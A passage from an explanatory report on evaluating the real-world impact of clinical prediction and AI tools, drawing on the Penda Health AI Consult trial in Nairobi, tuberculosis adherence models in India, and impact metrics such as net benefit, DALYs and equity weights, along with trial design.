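When places are plentiful, the clinic should flag more people to fill them. When places are scarce, flagging too many lets less needy people take places from the neediest, which Chan and colleagues call cannibalisation. They show that with ten places it is best to flag about 30 people, though this is only slightly better than flagging 40. Flagging no one because ten people will come anyway would be far worse, since the places would fill with people no needier than average.

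If only the ten neediest people asked for care, the total would be 9.5. A better prediction model cannot raise the total from 7.1 to 9.5, because the ranking is already perfect. But the clinic could use the same ranking again to serve the neediest of those who ask, which would raise the total to about 9.2, by a rough calculation. Chan and colleagues also consider this option, but point out that it can be impractical or seem unfair.

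Chan and colleagues simulated a warning system for sepsis, using data from eight hospitals in the NewYork-Presbyterian system. Commonly used cut-offs lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best one achieved. A model with an AUC of 0.806 could do up to 22.8% better than one with an AUC of 0.826, even when each used its best cut-off. They therefore propose an operational AUC, which averages only over the cut-offs that a hospital with a given capacity would use.

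These are simulations, and the method requires a planner to know how likely people are to respond. In the sepsis case, those people are staff rather than patients, because an alert helps only if it makes a clinician more likely to act. Hospitals can estimate the likelihood of a response from their own records, but it may change when staff tire of an alert or come to trust it.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

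Researchers have studied in unusual detail how staff respond to alerts at Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Better decisions during these visits could matter a great deal, because 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

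Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text that can interpret and write ordinary prose. Whenever an officer finishes part of the patient's record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends GPT-4o the notes without the patient's name, along with a summary of local guidelines and examples of good and bad practice. A green tick appears if there is no concern. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore. A red warning blocks the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes every decision.

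The design came from experience with an earlier version, which gave advice only when officers pressed a button, as they did in about 60% of visits. When Penda made the advice automatic, so many requests ran at once that answers arrived too late, and engineers had to rewrite the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some officers also typed their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, when even correct advice was useless, so Penda had to persuade them to write during the visit.

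*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics, although the counts for its two groups add up to 39,579. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers from the end of January to mid-April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians then rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval |
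|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The paper's figures imply that physicians still found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it. Two physicians rating the same treatment on a five-point scale also disagreed by more than one point a third of the time.

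The table covers March and April. In the introductory month before that, treatment errors fell by only 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. At first, officers with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues without it would have had. Penda then arranged coaching by respected colleagues and showed each officer how they compared with the others. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed near 40% without it. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because Penda was also still improving the software during the introductory month, but the language model was the same throughout.

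Patients' own reports were less clear. When Penda telephoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda got answers from fewer than two in five patients. OpenAI states in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that it paid for the study, and its staff also took part in the analysis.

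### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues tested the effect on patients directly. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, then enrolled 9,691 patients at the 16 clinics from April to July 2025. Research assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, then decided which patients had experienced treatment failure. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

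| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% (102 of 4,693) | 2.0% (94 of 4,654) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |

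None of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest improvement was in the written record. In 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool.

It is unclear how much of this improvement reached patients. Officers could copy text from AI Consult into the record, so the panel may partly have been rating GPT-4o's writing. For specific conditions, officers with the tool did not clearly diagnose or treat patients differently. For example, officers in both groups tested only 5% to 6% of the people they had identified as at risk of diabetes. But in an analysis the researchers added after the trial, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, so at least some prescriptions changed. The language model cost 4 cents per patient.

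### Why adjusting reversed the result

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult, with unadjusted odds 8% higher (odds ratio 1.08). After adjustment, however, the odds ratio indicates that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%.

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the mix of clinics probably accounts for much of it. They assigned officers rather than patients to the groups, and with about six officers per clinic, each clinic's patients could easily be split unevenly. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of the other patients, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure regardless of who treated them, the tool would look worse than it was.

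An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 84 failures in 2,800 patients (3%) | 48 in 1,200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 9 failures in 1,200 patients (0.75%) | 28 in 2,800 (1%) |
| Both | 93 failures in 4,000 patients (2.3%) | 76 in 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients treated with it attend clinic A. The trial's statistical model reduces this problem by allowing each clinic to have its own failure rate. It also allows for differences between officers, so one officer with many patients and many failures does not dominate the result.

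The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it comes closer to comparing officers who work in the same place. But it depends on a statistical model, and there were fewer than 200 failures across 16 clinics and 103 officers. A benefit visible before adjustment would be more convincing. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they are not independent confirmations because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

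### What the interval leaves open

The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase, including no effect. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

Preventing five treatment failures per 1,000 visits would still matter. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it would have around 2,000 fewer failures. At 4 cents a visit, the language model would cost $16,000 a year, or $8 for each failure prevented, not counting software and training. Readers can miss this possibility when a headline reports "no significant effect", though the trial also can't rule out that the model would prevent no failures.

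The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which the 2025 study gave little reason to expect. If treatment errors caused every failure and failures fell by the same percentage as errors, a 13% reduction would mean about 2.6 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By a rough calculation from the trial's margin of error, a new trial would need about 110,000 patients for a good chance of detecting a change that small, or about 32,000 if the true reduction is 23%.

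The researchers' own estimates are of the same order. In their paper, they estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death or hospital admission would require a sample of more than 100,000. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, who helped lead the trial, says detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000. The researchers decided not to extend the trial because of the cost and logistics.

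### Good advice that officers did not follow

The panel also reviewed GPT-4o's advice in 1,000 cases with a red warning. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in 42.4%, or about 92% in total. It rated the advice neutral in 4.0% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%.

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. They may have had good reasons for not following it, such as a patient who could not pay for a test or a detail that was not in the notes. However, the panel thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

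These figures suggest that the way staff responded to the advice limited the tool's effect more than bad advice did. If all the advice had been good, the share of good advice would have risen by only 9%. If officers had fully followed every recommendation, the share fully followed would have risen fivefold, although they would also have followed more bad advice.

The review covers only cases in which the tool raised a red warning, so it cannot measure how often the tool showed a green tick beside a serious mistake. In screening-test terms, the 92% is closer to precision than to sensitivity.

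### Weighing the explanations

The most certain explanation for the unclear result is that treatment failure is rare. Most people who visit a primary care clinic have a minor illness and recover even if the officer makes a mistake. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). These recoveries also explain how the failure rate could be only 2% despite the high rate of treatment errors in the 2025 study. The rarity of failure explains why the trial could not detect a small benefit, but it doesn't tell us whether there was one.

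Fourteen days of follow-up may have been too short to show a benefit. Untreated high blood pressure rarely causes harm within two weeks, and the benefits of treating it take years to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A diagnosis like this could change a child's life without affecting a 14-day failure rate. But longer follow-up would show a benefit only if officers diagnosed or treated more of these conditions, and the trial found no sign that they did so for high blood pressure.

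There is better evidence for the effect of staff response. In the 2025 study, errors fell much more after Penda began coaching officers to resolve red warnings. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, to measure the tool's effect in routine use. A programme that introduced AI Consult with strong coaching might do better, though coaching takes time from senior staff, who are scarce in most health systems.

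Officers without the tool may also have benefited from it. They worked in the same clinics as colleagues who had it and could discuss cases with them. The trial also began four days after the 2025 study ended, and that study found that officers with AI Consult learned to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared. If Penda's officers were assigned afresh for the trial, many of those working without the tool had used it until the week before. Both effects would make the tool look less useful than it is.

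Agweyu and colleagues add that the tool might achieve more in a weaker clinic, because Penda already had regular audits and feedback. But such a clinic may also lack the electronic records, reliable internet and in-house laboratory that make the advice usable.

Finally, GPT-4o is an old model. OpenAI reported in July 2025 that its later model o3 had doubled GPT-4o's score on HealthBench, the company's test of medical conversations, and far stronger models have followed. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would advise the same officers. Penda put speed ahead of the best possible reasoning when it chose GPT-4o, because advice that arrives after a decision can't affect it.

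A stronger model could catch problems that GPT-4o missed. The review of red warnings did not measure those misses. Officers might also pay more attention to a stronger model's recommendations if fewer of them were unhelpful. Njeri finds the existing ones helpful about half the time and seldom wrong the rest of the time. Testing these effects would require measuring what officers do with the new model's advice and how their patients fare, since GPT-4o's advice showed no clear benefit despite its 92% rating.

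## How to define an impact metric

Wadhwani AI's tuberculosis tool predicts at the start of treatment which patients are likely to do badly. Wadhwani AI reports 20% fewer adverse outcomes among patients who received follow-up, but does not say what it compared them with. If it compared them with flagged patients who received no follow-up, some of the gap may exist because staff could not find people who had moved away or already stopped treatment. If it used patients from an earlier year, a better drug supply could explain part of the fall. NDTV's *AI In Healthcare* reports an official Indian statement that credits AI tools with a 27% cut in adverse tuberculosis outcomes. Readers would need to know the comparison behind each figure to tell whether the two agree.

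### Six choices

An impact metric's definition has to state the outcome, the comparison, the population, the time horizon, the capacity and the weights, which set how much each kind of harm, cost or patient counts. The table gives these choices for the Nairobi trial of AI Consult and for a ranking metric that Kulkarni, Golechha and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Treatment Adherence of Tuberculosis Patients at Scale*, designed for India's tuberculosis programme.

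| Choice | Nairobi trial | Tuberculosis ranking metric |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Treatment failure | A break in treatment of 30 days or more |
| Comparison | Officers without the tool | Choosing patients at random or by a simple rule |
| Population | Patients at 16 clinics | Patients in four Indian states who started treatment in late 2020 |
| Time horizon | 14 days | The course of treatment, usually six months |
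| Capacity | Advice at every visit | Extra attention for 20% of patients |
| Weights | Every failure counts equally | Every lost patient counts equally, and false alarms cost nothing |

The weights are the easiest choice to overlook, because a metric that counts everyone equally seems to have none.

### Cases found among the patients staff can see

The simplest impact metrics need only stored records and a figure for capacity. Health officials told Kulkarni and colleagues that staff could give extra attention to about 20% of their patients. The researchers therefore measured

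recall at k = lost patients among the k% with the highest scores / all lost patients

A "lost" patient is one whose treatment stopped for at least 30 days in a row. Because capacity varies from place to place, recall was also averaged over every k from 10 to 40, and that average was used to choose between candidate models.

The data covered 678,952 patients. On the 325,190 held out of training, the model's recall at 20 was 62%. The best of three simple rules found 33% of lost patients, and random selection would find 20%. From these results, Kulkarni and colleagues calculate that the model would keep 5,587 patients from dropping out over six months, compared with 2,974 for the rule and 1,808 for random selection.

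Those figures are the number of lost patients in the top 20%, so they equal the number of patients saved only if extra attention works every time. If it worked one time in five, the model would save 1,117 patients and the rule 595, and the model's advantage would shrink from 2,613 patients to 523. It is also unclear what the model should be compared with, because staff do not seem to follow a standard rule at present, but their own judgement is probably better than chance.

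The model found 92% of lost patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis and 59% of those with ordinary tuberculosis. Patients with drug-resistant disease already get more intensive care, so flagging them may change little. A metric closer to impact would count only patients whom staff would otherwise have overlooked. *Deploying clinical machine learning?* similarly suggests measuring how much time a stroke triage model saves compared with usual care.

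### Net benefit

Recall ignores false alarms, and about 91% of the patients flagged in India would have stayed in treatment anyway. Net benefit subtracts the false alarms, weighted by how bad they are:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people and t is the cut-off, the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. At a cut-off of 10%, a false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a case found.

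Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people are ill, and a model flags 40 of them along with 200 healthy people. Its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.200/9, or 0.018. Treating no one scores 0, and treating everyone scores 0.050 − 0.950/9, or −0.056. The model's score is equivalent to finding 18 ill people per 1,000 with no false alarms. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), a gain of 0.01 is also equivalent to finding one more case per 100 people with no extra false alarms, whatever the cut-off.

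Since clinicians disagree about the cut-off, researchers usually draw a decision curve, which plots a model's net benefit over a range of cut-offs alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, beat both alternatives at every cut-off from 5% to 40%. At 10%, its counts give a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for extensive surgery on every woman, a difference equivalent to 13 fewer needless operations per 100 women. This gain is useful, but perhaps smaller than readers would expect from an AUC of 0.91, because almost half of these women had cancer and operating on all of them was already a reasonable policy.

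Expected cost is a related measure that uses fixed weights for each type of error to find the cut-off with the lowest total cost. For ADNEX, with a missed cancer weighted as nine times as bad as a false alarm, that cut-off was 6% rather than the 10% implied by the weights, probably because the model underestimated risk. Such errors lower a model's net benefit, while expected cost shows how well the model could perform with a better cut-off.

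Neither calculation accounts for a limit on how many people staff can see. In the invented example, suppose staff can see only 60 of the 240 people flagged and pick them at random. They will see about 10 ill people and 50 healthy ones, and net benefit falls to 0.010 − 0.050/9, or about 0.004. If they instead see the 60 people with the highest scores, and 20 of those are ill, net benefit is 0.016, almost as high as with no limit.

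Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call a model's net benefit under limited resources the realized net benefit. They calculated it for a hypothetical model that chooses patients for intensive care when only three beds are free. Letting the hospital convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovered some of the benefit lost to the bed limit, but with a higher penalty for false alarms. A hospital can do this calculation before the model affects anyone's care, and may find that extra beds are a more urgent need than the model.

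### Utility when places are limited

Net benefit treats every case found as equally valuable, even though some patients gain far more from treatment than others. Ferzana scores an allocation by the benefit to each patient instead:

realised utility = Σ wᵢrᵢ over patients served − λ Σ wᵢ over patients not served

Here wᵢ is the severity of patient i's condition, rᵢ is how much the treatment lowers the patient's risk, and λ is a penalty for leaving severe cases without care.

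The penalty can change which patients get a place. Serving a patient adds wᵢrᵢ and removes a penalty of λwᵢ, so it raises the metric by wᵢ(rᵢ + λ). Suppose one patient has a severity of 3 and would gain 5 percentage points, and another has a severity of 1 and would gain 20. Without a penalty, the second patient has priority (0.20 against 0.15), but the first has priority once λ exceeds 0.025. Anyone who reports this metric should therefore report λ and show how the results change with it.

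Ferzana also proposes dividing realised utility by the most achievable with the same places and perfect information. In the earlier example, ten home visits assigned by risk ranking averted 0.5 bad outcomes when 2 were possible, a ratio of 25%. A programme with a low ratio should change how it chooses patients, and one already at 95% needs more places or a better treatment. Chan and colleagues express a similar loss as the extra staff needed to make up for it. In their sepsis simulation, a hospital using a poor cut-off would need about 67% more nurse capacity to match the results of the best cut-off.

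Utility is harder to calculate from stored data than recall or net benefit, because records seldom show how much each patient would gain.

### Bad outcomes averted

A health ministry will usually care more about a count of events:

bad outcomes averted = number expected without the model − number with it

Before a model is in use, its impact has to be estimated by simulation. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation for patients likely to return to the emergency department at a Los Angeles hospital. Each day, a health worker sees the two patients with the highest predicted risk who haven't already been chosen. The simulation counts the return visits this would prevent and subtracts the worker's wages from the money saved. The results depend heavily on how often the intervention is assumed to work.

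Once a model is in use, staff can count the outcomes with it, but they still need a comparison to estimate the outcomes without it. For example, The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) gives the counts with software for a screening programme in Delhi's slums. Staff X-rayed 168,568 people, the software flagged 18,377, and laboratory tests confirmed tuberculosis in 877, or one in every 192 people screened.

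The figure of 877 counts the cases found but does not measure impact. In a national survey, more than 40% of people with confirmed tuberculosis lacked the usual symptoms. If the same was true in Delhi, camps that tested only people with symptoms would have missed at least 350 of the 877. With no camps, even more would have been missed at first, but some of those people would have reached a clinic later, when they were sicker. For them, the impact is the months of illness and infection avoided, which the count does not include.

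### Years of healthy life and what they cost

A programme that prevents deaths and one that prevents blindness need a common unit if they compete for the same budget. The usual one is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which stands for one lost year of healthy life:

DALYs = deaths × years of life remaining + cases × disability weight × years of illness

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose a programme prevents 10 deaths among people with 40 years left to live, and 100 illnesses that last half a year and have a weight of 0.3. It averts 400 DALYs from deaths and 15 from illness, or 415 in total. One death more or fewer changes the total by 40, which is more than all the illnesses contribute, so an uncertain estimate of deaths makes the total uncertain.

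The choice of life expectancy in the formula is also a judgement about fairness. If the formula used local life expectancy, preventing a death in Sierra Leone would count for less than preventing one at the same age in Japan. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of DALY estimates, avoids this by using one standard life expectancy for everyone.

Dividing the extra cost by the DALYs averted gives the cost per year of healthy life. If the programme costs $83,000 more than usual care, that is $200. But the ratio can mislead when either number is negative. A programme that saves $10,000 and averts 10 DALYs has a ratio of −$1,000, and so does one that costs $10,000 and causes 10 DALYs. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* recommends a difference instead:

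incremental net benefit = V × DALYs averted − extra cost

V is the most the planner will pay to avert one DALY. At a V of $500, the programme's incremental net benefit is $124,500, and any figure above zero favours going ahead. Incremental net benefit is a sum of money, unlike the net benefit of a prediction model.

The ratio also leaves out patients whom a programme never reaches, so a programme that helps ten patients can have the same ratio as one that helps ten thousand. *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* examined a British precision-medicine programme that relies on laboratory tests. A shortage of laboratory staff raised the cost per unit of health to £40,322 and reduced the programme's net monetary benefit by about £0.8 million. Low awareness among the bodies that pay for care did not change the ratio, but it reduced the net monetary benefit by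 £4.9 million.

V should depend on what else the money could buy. The limit of $50,000 to $100,000 that Chung and colleagues applied to medicines in Sierra Leone suits a much richer health system. If the country's health ministry could avert a DALY elsewhere for $200, then spending $1,000 to avert one would use money that could have averted five. The researchers' estimate of $5.24 is far below $200, but a cost a hundred times higher would exceed it.

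Precise cost data also cannot make up for a poor outcome measure. *Applying the net-benefit framework for assessing cost-effectiveness of interventions* calculated a net benefit for each household in a survey of an insurance scheme in Nouna, Burkina Faso. Its measure of effect was the use of health services, so a visit that didn't help the patient counted as much as one that saved a life.

### Who gains

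All of these metrics combine results across people, so a good total can hide a very unequal distribution. Kulkarni and colleagues first used one cut-off for all four Indian states, which flagged 20% of patients overall. They then set a separate cut-off for each district to flag 20% of the patients there.

| State | Patients flagged with one cut-off | Lost patients found with one cut-off | Lost patients found with district cut-offs |
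|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 25% | 67% | 61% |
| Maharashtra | 14% | 61% | 68% |
| Karnataka | 12% | 52% | 67% |
| West Bengal | 11% | 40% | 57% |

With a single cut-off, a patient in West Bengal who was about to drop out was much less likely to get help than one in Uttar Pradesh. The researchers write that a single cut-off finds more patients overall, but their figures for the states imply almost no difference (62% against 63%). District cut-offs are also more practical, since staff in West Bengal cannot make home visits in Uttar Pradesh.

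District cut-offs did little for women, however. With a single cut-off, the model found 56% of the women who dropped out and 65% of the men; district cut-offs raised these figures to 58% and 66%. If the model had found women as often as men with the single cut-off, it would have flagged about 260 more of the women who dropped out.

Subgroup reporting makes such gaps visible and leaves readers to judge them. It works badly for very small groups. Only 4 of the 137 transgender patients in the data dropped out, so the model's recall for them could be almost anything above a third. Subgroup reporting also gives planners no rule for choosing between an option with a better total and one with a fairer distribution.

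Equity weights answer that question by counting benefits to some groups more than others:

weighted benefit = Σ w_g × B_g

Here B_g is the total benefit to group g and w_g is its weight. Suppose one programme averts 90 DALYs in a city and 10 in the surrounding villages, while another averts 45 in the city and 40 in the villages. The first has the higher unweighted total, 100 against 85. If a DALY in a village counts double, the second has the higher weighted total, 125 against 110.

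The two programmes have equal weighted totals at a village weight of 1.5. Reporting this break-even weight is often more useful than choosing a weight, because people who disagree on the exact weight may still agree that it is above or below 1.5. A weighted total alone would hide the distribution again, so the results for each group should appear beside it.

A planner can also set a minimum for each group and maximise the total while meeting those minimums. The district cut-offs are a rule of this kind. They guarantee every district an equal share of attention, but patients at risk may still be more likely to be found in some districts than in others.

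### Objections and replies

Many of these weights are open to dispute. Van Calster and colleagues accept that the harm of a false alarm can vary with the patient, the health system and even the clinician. Percent correct has weights too, since it counts both errors equally. Decision curves and break-even weights show whether the dispute affects which option is better. If one option is better across the range of weights that reasonable people would accept, they can agree on it without agreeing on the weights. If the ranking changes within that range, the metric can't determine the choice, and someone with the authority to decide has to make it openly.

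Impact metrics are also hard to compare between sites. The highest possible net benefit equals the share of people who are ill, so it is 0.05 in a clinic where 5% are ill and 0.20 where 20% are. Some researchers divide by this share to get a score with a maximum of 1. Others object that a model's usefulness depends partly on how many people are ill, and they seem right if the purpose is to decide where to use it. Suppose the invented model moves to a clinic where only 1% of people are ill, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Its net benefit at the 10% cut-off falls from 0.018 to −0.015, so the clinic would do better without it, even though its AUC could be the same in both places. Cabitza and colleagues recommend reporting net benefit for several plausible local rates of disease, which would show the second clinic this problem in advance.

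The hardest objection to answer is that metrics can be gamed. A developer can raise recall by flagging more people. Kulkarni and colleagues added extra copies of records from districts where the model had found less than 30% of lost patients. Average recall there rose from 18% to 33%, but the model also flagged a larger share of patients. A programme paid for each tuberculosis case it finds could improve its figures by avoiding remote villages. Analysts can choose a cut-off, a time horizon or a comparison after seeing which one makes the model look best.

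Developers can also game accuracy scores, as when those building malaria models add objects that are easy to dismiss to the test data. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing the protocol in advance and sharing code and data where possible. Reporting recall alongside the share of people flagged would expose the simplest trick, which is to raise recall by flagging everyone. A definition that names the villages a programme must serve makes it harder to leave them out, but only if someone outside the programme checks.

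### What accuracy scores are still good for

Van Calster and colleagues still want researchers to report accuracy scores. The published version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), assesses 32 measures and lists four items as essential to report: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition.

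They judged each measure by two tests. A measure should be "proper", meaning that on average no model can score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. It should also either account correctly for the harms of different errors or leave them out. Seventeen measures passed both tests. Only the F1 score, a popular average of precision and sensitivity, failed both, partly because it ignores people the model correctly identifies as healthy.

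Developers can calculate AUC and calibration early, without any agreement on weights or capacity, and drop a model that ranks patients little better than chance before anyone pays for a trial. Both measures need enough patients. Early recommendations were for at least 100 to 200 people with the outcome, and newer methods calculate the number needed for each model.

These scores also help explain a disappointing net benefit. A low AUC suggests that the model needs more informative inputs, while poor calibration may need only a small correction, like the one Smart Triage needed in Kenya.

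## How to validate an impact metric

Suppose a programme starts using a model to choose which women to telephone, and the women then listen to more of its health messages. They might have listened more without the model, and the extra listening might have done nothing for their health. A good trial can show that the model caused the extra listening but still leave open whether the listening improved the women's health, because a model can raise a metric that has little to do with health.

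### Estimating effects from past records

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one rule for choosing patients to estimate how well another rule would have worked. Suppose a clinic used to pick one patient in ten at random for a home visit, and wants to know what would happen if it visited everyone a model flags. Researchers keep only the patients whose past care matches the new rule: flagged patients who got a visit and unflagged patients who did not. They then use weights to make up for the others:

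estimated average outcome = (1/n) Σ outcomeᵢ / pᵢ

The sum is over the matching patients, n is the total number of patients, and pᵢ is the probability that patient i would get the care they got. A flagged patient who got a visit had a 10% chance of getting one, so she counts as ten patients. An unflagged patient who got no visit had a 90% chance of not getting one, so she counts as about 1.1 patients.

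If the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, only about ten of those 100 will have had a visit, and the estimate for the whole flagged group depends on those ten. Repeated decisions make this worse, because a plan to visit someone in three particular weeks matches the past care of about one patient in 1,000.

Like other estimates from past care, this one fails if staff chose patients for unrecorded reasons or never visited some kinds of patient. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, want developers to use the method much more but warn that its assumptions may not hold in practice.

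Verma and colleagues explain that ARMMAN's decision-focused model learned by maximising an estimate of this kind. Such a model can learn to exploit the estimate's errors, so its developers need separate records, and eventually a trial, to check the model. For ARMMAN, the estimate from past records and the later trial both favoured decision-focused learning by about three to one, although they measured listening differently.

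### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on new patients as they arrive, but staff do not see its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC had been 0.90 in development and fell to 0.50 in the trial, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and their images were in a different format. After the developers dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

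Silent trials can also reveal that a model depends on information staff do not yet have when they need the prediction, according to *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems. Because nobody acts on the output during a silent trial, the model cannot change the outcomes used to score it, but the trial cannot measure impact either. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent trials have no formal guidance and that researchers use the term "silent trial" in different ways.

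### Comparisons without randomisation

The easiest way to look for impact is to compare results before and after a programme starts, but results can also improve for other reasons. Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge*, followed 2,016 pregnant women in Mumbai, three-quarters of whom received ARMMAN's automated messages. Both the women who received messages and those who didn't knew more about maternal health after the birth than before it. If the study had followed only the women who received messages, what women learn from having a baby would have been counted as an effect of the messages.

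Measuring only the people who receive an intervention can also understate its effect. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports that listening rose by 3.6% among women whom ARMMAN's health workers telephoned and fell by 8.5% among similar women who got no call. Looking only at the women who got calls would have missed most of this difference.

When software shows an alert only above a certain risk, *DEPLOYR* suggests comparing patients just above and just below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 40%, patients at 39% and 41% are nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes between them is probably due to the alert. This comparison takes few resources, but it gives little information about the alert's effect on patients at 90%, and there may be few patients near the cut-off.

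A staggered rollout introduces the model at some sites first and uses those still waiting as the comparison, as Sierra Leone's government did with medicines. Drawing lots for the order keeps officials from starting with the best-run sites. Nationwide changes, such as a new drug supply, also show up at the waiting sites, but an outbreak that affects only the early sites does not. Once every site has the model, no comparison remains for measuring long-term effects.

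### Randomising patients or clinics

Randomising individual patients makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. Randomisation works less well when the groups mix, as they did in Nairobi. In the mMitra trial, another organisation accidentally signed up 16 of the women who were not supposed to receive messages.

The impact of a model that allocates a scarce service is also hard to measure, because most people in the model's group never receive the service. Suppose each group has 10,000 women, and the model chooses 1,000 in one group for a call that raises their chance of listening by 20 percentage points. That group's average rises by only 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

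In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (2024), Boehmer, Nair and colleagues instead compare everyone the model selected with everyone it would have selected in the control group. In the example, this gives an effect of 20 points with a margin of error of about 4.4 points, which is roughly three times as precise relative to the effect. In their simulations, the method usually more than halved the margin, and when there were very few places, it cut the margin to as little as an eighth. They also worked out how to calculate valid margins for such trials, which is difficult because one woman's chance of a call depends on who else is in the group. Their reanalysis of ARMMAN's second trial confirmed its original conclusions.

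Cluster randomisation assigns whole clinics, villages or hospitals to each trial group, which keeps the groups apart but requires more patients. *A mobile messaging service for families on postnatal knowledge and practices* (Johnston, Suri and colleagues, 2025) used this design in 24 Indian hospitals, 15 of which promoted the service on their maternity wards.

### How many patients a trial needs

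Suppose a model might cut a bad outcome from 2% of patients to 1.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.015. This gives 7.84 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients per group and 21,600 in total.

Patients at the same clinic share its staff, its stock and its local diseases, so each additional one provides less new information than a patient from elsewhere. Pagel, Prost and colleagues (2011), in *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes*, give the standard correction:

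design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per site. The ICC, or intracluster correlation coefficient, is the share of total variation that is between sites. It is 0 if patients at one site are no more alike than patients at different sites, and 1 if everyone at a site has the same outcome. In five trials in India, Bangladesh and Malawi, the ICC for newborn deaths ranged from about 0.0003 to 0.003.

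| Patients per site | ICC | Design effect | Patients per group | Sites per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual randomisation | – | 1 | 10,800 | – |
| 200 | 0.001 | 1.2 | 12,900 | 65 |
| 200 | 0.003 | 1.6 | 17,200 | 87 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 3.0 | 32,400 | 17 |
| 2,000 | 0.003 | 7.0 | 75,500 | 38 |

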